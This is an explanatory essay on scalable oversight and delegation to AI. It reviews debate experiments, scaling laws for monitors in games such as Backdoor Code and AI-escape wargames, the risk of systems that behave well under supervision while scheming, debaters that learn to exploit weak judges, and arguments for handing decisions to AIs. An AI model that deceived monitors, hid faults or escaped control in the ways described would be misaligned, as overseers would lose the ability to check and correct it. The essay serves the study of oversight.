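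In response to similar criticism, Hanson said that the existing models with less rational principals don't produce huge rents, and that anyone who expects AI to be different should offer a model that shows it. Competition may also keep rents low, since AI systems are easy to copy. But copies of one system may also coordinate easily, and Hanson lists coordination between agents among the things that make delegation harder. The economic literature is weak evidence for either side because it has hardly studied the case they disagree about.

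### Ways for a weaker overseer to judge

Methods of scalable oversight are meant to let people judge work they could not judge unaided. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter, explains that they require checking to be easier than producing, and that it helps if a task can be split into parts. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a long program contains a hidden way in for intruders. She could try several methods:

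- Splitting the task: as in iterated amplification, she combines the answers to small questions about parts of the program, and may miss dangers that arise between them.
- Debate: one AI system argues that the program is safe and another that it isn't. The second can win by pointing to the dangerous line, which she can then check. She learns little if both systems miss the flaw or agree to hide it.
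- Critiques by a trusted model: a weaker system that she already trusts inspects the program. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models produced output that was harder to criticise but also became better critics.
- Training on a weaker model's labels: the weaker system marks many programs as safe or unsafe, and the stronger one learns from these labels. If the mistakes in them are random, the stronger system may still learn the real difference. If the weaker system always misses the same trick, the stronger one may learn that the trick is safe.

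Most of the recent evidence concerns debate. Earlier experiments compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in these experiments were less accurate with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time than with two debaters. When the consultant was a person, judges often made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

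### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people and several language models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known topics in science and technology. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns each. Carro and colleagues selected the human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

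| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but they were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The people who met a consultant started out more accurate, so the two gains are not fully comparable. The voting result comes from combining individual answers afterwards, and letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

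Among judges who had read a debate, those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that sample. An overseer could therefore improve her accuracy by acting only on confident verdicts, but she would have to set aside almost three-quarters of the cases.

Among language models, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma got much worse, while the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also primed models with true or false beliefs and had them discuss the debates in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. An overseer who uses a panel of models to judge a debate therefore has good reason to choose different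 models.

Two advisers may also do better if they don't compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they agreed. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3% but lowered that of stronger ones by 2.8% and 3.7%. The comparison across judges used only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Agreement is also less reassuring when the advisers share a blind spot or an interest in deceiving the judge.

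The debaters in these experiments followed instructions and were not trained to win. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train debaters. In one, training with a weaker judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what was wanted) than ordinary training on an AI system's feedback. Training can therefore make an agent both more helpful to its overseer and better at misleading her.

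### When the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how an overseer's chances fall as the agent becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which a monitor tries to stop an opponent:

- Mafia: five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
- Debate: a judge tries to choose the right side.
- Backdoor Code: a monitor looks for a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program.
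- Wargames: the opponent plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, and a third model decides what happens.

They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the monitor's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the monitor wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A monitor rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. Each model also had a general rating, based on people's votes on which model gives better answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with that rating.

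A weak overseer might not need to cover the whole gap at once. It could check a slightly stronger system, which would then check a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. With the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues calculated these chances of successfully overseeing a system 400 general points stronger:

| Game | Chance of success |
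|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate looks much better only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In all four games, oversight becomes even less likely to succeed as the capability gap between the agent and its overseer grows.

Whether extra steps help depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. The next table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to an agent 800 points above the first overseer, and assumes that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game. It compares a case where an overseer as capable as the agent would win 99% of the time with one where it would win half the time.

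| Steps | Game that favours the overseer | Even game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | under 0.1% |

In the even game, every overseer still faces a system stronger than itself, so it wins each step less than half the time, and adding steps lowers the overall chance of success. A principal should therefore look for tasks in which an equally capable checker would almost always win, and try to make other tasks more like them.

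Nobody has tested such a chain in these games. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the rest from the fitted lines, assuming that skill keeps rising with general ability. In the Backdoor Code games actually played, even the strongest opponents won barely more than half their games against the weakest monitors. More capable opponents more often wrote hidden faults that worked, but they were no better at concealing them from the monitors. The models were also playing assigned roles, and they are now well behind the best systems.

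Even a high chance of success may not be enough if people have to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of AI brings a 5% risk of losing control for good, people are more likely than not to have lost it after 14 generations.

### Learning from weaker agents

Some people expect to solve such problems as they appear. Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, compares AI safety to aircraft safety, which engineers achieved by finding and fixing one fault after another.

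In a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, a man named Decker falls into Hell and has to work for demons, who are strong but very slow. They beat him for mistakes and escape attempts, and after a while he stops making either. The demons, who number only about ten thousand, then plan to create ten million human servants stronger than they are. When Decker asks how they will stay in control, they tell him that beatings have always worked.

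The servant's obedience doesn't help the demons predict whether he would revolt once he could win, because he would obey now whether he had accepted his position or was waiting for a better chance. If they thought there was a 50% chance that he would revolt, a year of obedience should leave it at 50%. They would need evidence that differs between the two cases, such as how he behaves when he believes he could escape, or his thoughts, if they could read them.

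The story stipulates that Decker wants to be free, which may not be true of an AI system. Alexander accepts that training could give AI systems values that last even when nobody can punish them, but he argues that good behaviour under supervision doesn't show that training has done so. Decker's method works when people discover a fault and those in charge survive it. Aircraft engineers can ground a fleet after a crash, but they couldn't count on doing so if the aircraft could stop them.

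### Asking before acting

People could let a very capable system do most of the work but keep the important decisions for themselves. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes training AI systems to ask a person for approval before doing anything consequential, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The person would have to understand the reasons, costs and benefits rather than just click a button, so the AI system might have to teach them the background first and even quiz them.

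Developers could start on this now, and it would already help against fraud, since an assistant would ask before giving a password to a stranger's website. But real understanding takes time. If an AI-run company made 1,000 consequential decisions a day and each took half an hour to understand, it would need 63 people working eight-hour days to approve them all. If it asked about only 48, three people would be enough, but nobody would have approved the other 952.

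Schulman calls his proposal deeply flawed. It slows everything down, so there would be strong pressure to drop it. He is more worried that regulators would use it to protect jobs by forbidding AI systems to do things they do well. The proposal also relies on the system seeking approval to teach the person who grants it, and that person can pass a quiz on everything the system has told them without learning what it left out. The overseer would need a second source of information, such as an opposing AI system rewarded for finding omissions.

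### Handing over the development of AI

If people can no longer follow the reasons, approval adds nothing, and they have to choose between deferring and doing without the agent. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing over almost all the work of building new AI systems, making them safe and deciding on strategy. For this to go well, several things would have to be true of the systems that take over:

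- They are not scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while planning to gain power.
- They let a chosen group of people correct them, and they leave long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth, to human beings.
- They do good work even where nobody can check it and there is little feedback, for example when they anticipate new dangers or decide how fast to proceed.
- They can deal with outside threats in time, including rival AI projects and terrorists.

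These systems don't have to be perfect at the start. Redwood hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each system is good enough to make the next one more trustworthy. Similarly, a teacher who can recognise his own mistakes may train better teachers instead of passing those mistakes on. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how easy it would be to enter.

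Keeping new systems trustworthy also takes time. Suppose the first systems could make six months' worth of progress in ability, but each month of progress required another half-month of safety work. They would need nine months in total, so a rival three months behind would catch up unless they could slow it down or bargain with it. Redwood tentatively guesses that, after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. The essay mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming.

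Redwood would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, roughly at the level of the best human experts. Such systems could work more than 30 times as fast as people and would be less likely to scheme than more capable ones. Before a full handover, people could defer to AI on some tasks and keep control of others. Redwood considers a rushed handover very dangerous, but thinks it may be the best option if no more time is available.

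People would still have to judge the work they can't check by the work they can. A system might be excellent at both, or it might have learned to be careful only where someone could catch its errors. Full deference of this kind also comes close to letting an agent make every decision, which requires total trust as Dorst and colleagues define it.

### Whether people should give up the decisions

Redwood wants humans to keep deciding what the future should be like. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually hand most of those decisions to AIs too. The essay, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, much cleverer, and fast enough for decisions that can't wait. Societies have repeatedly made terrible moral mistakes, and systems that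 reflect on moral questions might avoid future ones.

The handover would come only after strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. The systems would also need stable preferences, skill in philosophy, a willingness to change their minds, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

The obvious worry is that most people would lose their say in the most important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and that perhaps only the quality of decisions matters, not who makes them. Most future beings may also be digital minds, and keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise them. As a compromise, people could control the solar system while AI systems decided how to use the rest of space.

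Voters can remove a representative they dislike, but people might not be able to take power back from much more capable systems. Better decisions would not fully make up for losing self-government if, as Mill thought, it is valuable in itself. If digital minds had equal votes, nine billion copies of one system would outvote eight billion people every time, so whoever owned enough chips to run the copies could decide the result.

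The case that AI systems are more virtuous than people is also weak so far. Bentham's Bulldog notes that AI systems usually give more reasonable answers than most people do, but a system that sought influence would have good reason to give the same answers. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that handing over to a misaligned system would be extremely bad, and discusses whether to hand over rather than when.

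### When rivals delegate

A principal who doubts all of this can still refuse to delegate, but refusing puts them at a greater disadvantage once others delegate. Christiano made this point about Hanson's young king. When the king next door gets much cleverer ministers, the boy has to leave more and more to his own ministers to keep up in a contest he no longer understands. The rival's actions lower $V_p$ in the condition for delegating.

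Suppose two companies each earn 100 with people in charge. A company that puts AI systems in charge takes 30 from a rival that doesn't, but loses 20 on average because the systems are not fully aligned. The table shows what the first company earns.

| First company | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps people in charge | 100 | 70 |
| Hands over | 110 | 80 |

Each company earns more by handing control to the agent, whatever its rival does, so both do it and each earns 80 instead of 100. Both would keep people in charge if they expected to lose more than 30 from misalignment, but they may ignore losses that fall on everyone else. Competition can also discourage careless delegation if the harm shows up quickly and customers leave, but not if the harm stays hidden for years.

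Countries face the same pressure. *What failure looks like* predicts that states that slowed down substantially would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Companies that are able to supervise their systems may also choose not to. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by providing better monitoring tools, but companies may not use them if they are too expensive or time-consuming.

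Two rivals who would both prefer to keep people in charge could agree to do so, provided each could check on the other. An inspector would have to find out how often human managers reject the AI system's recommendations, and whether they can explain the ones they accept. Counting the managers would not be enough, because a company could keep them all and have them approve whatever the system recommends.
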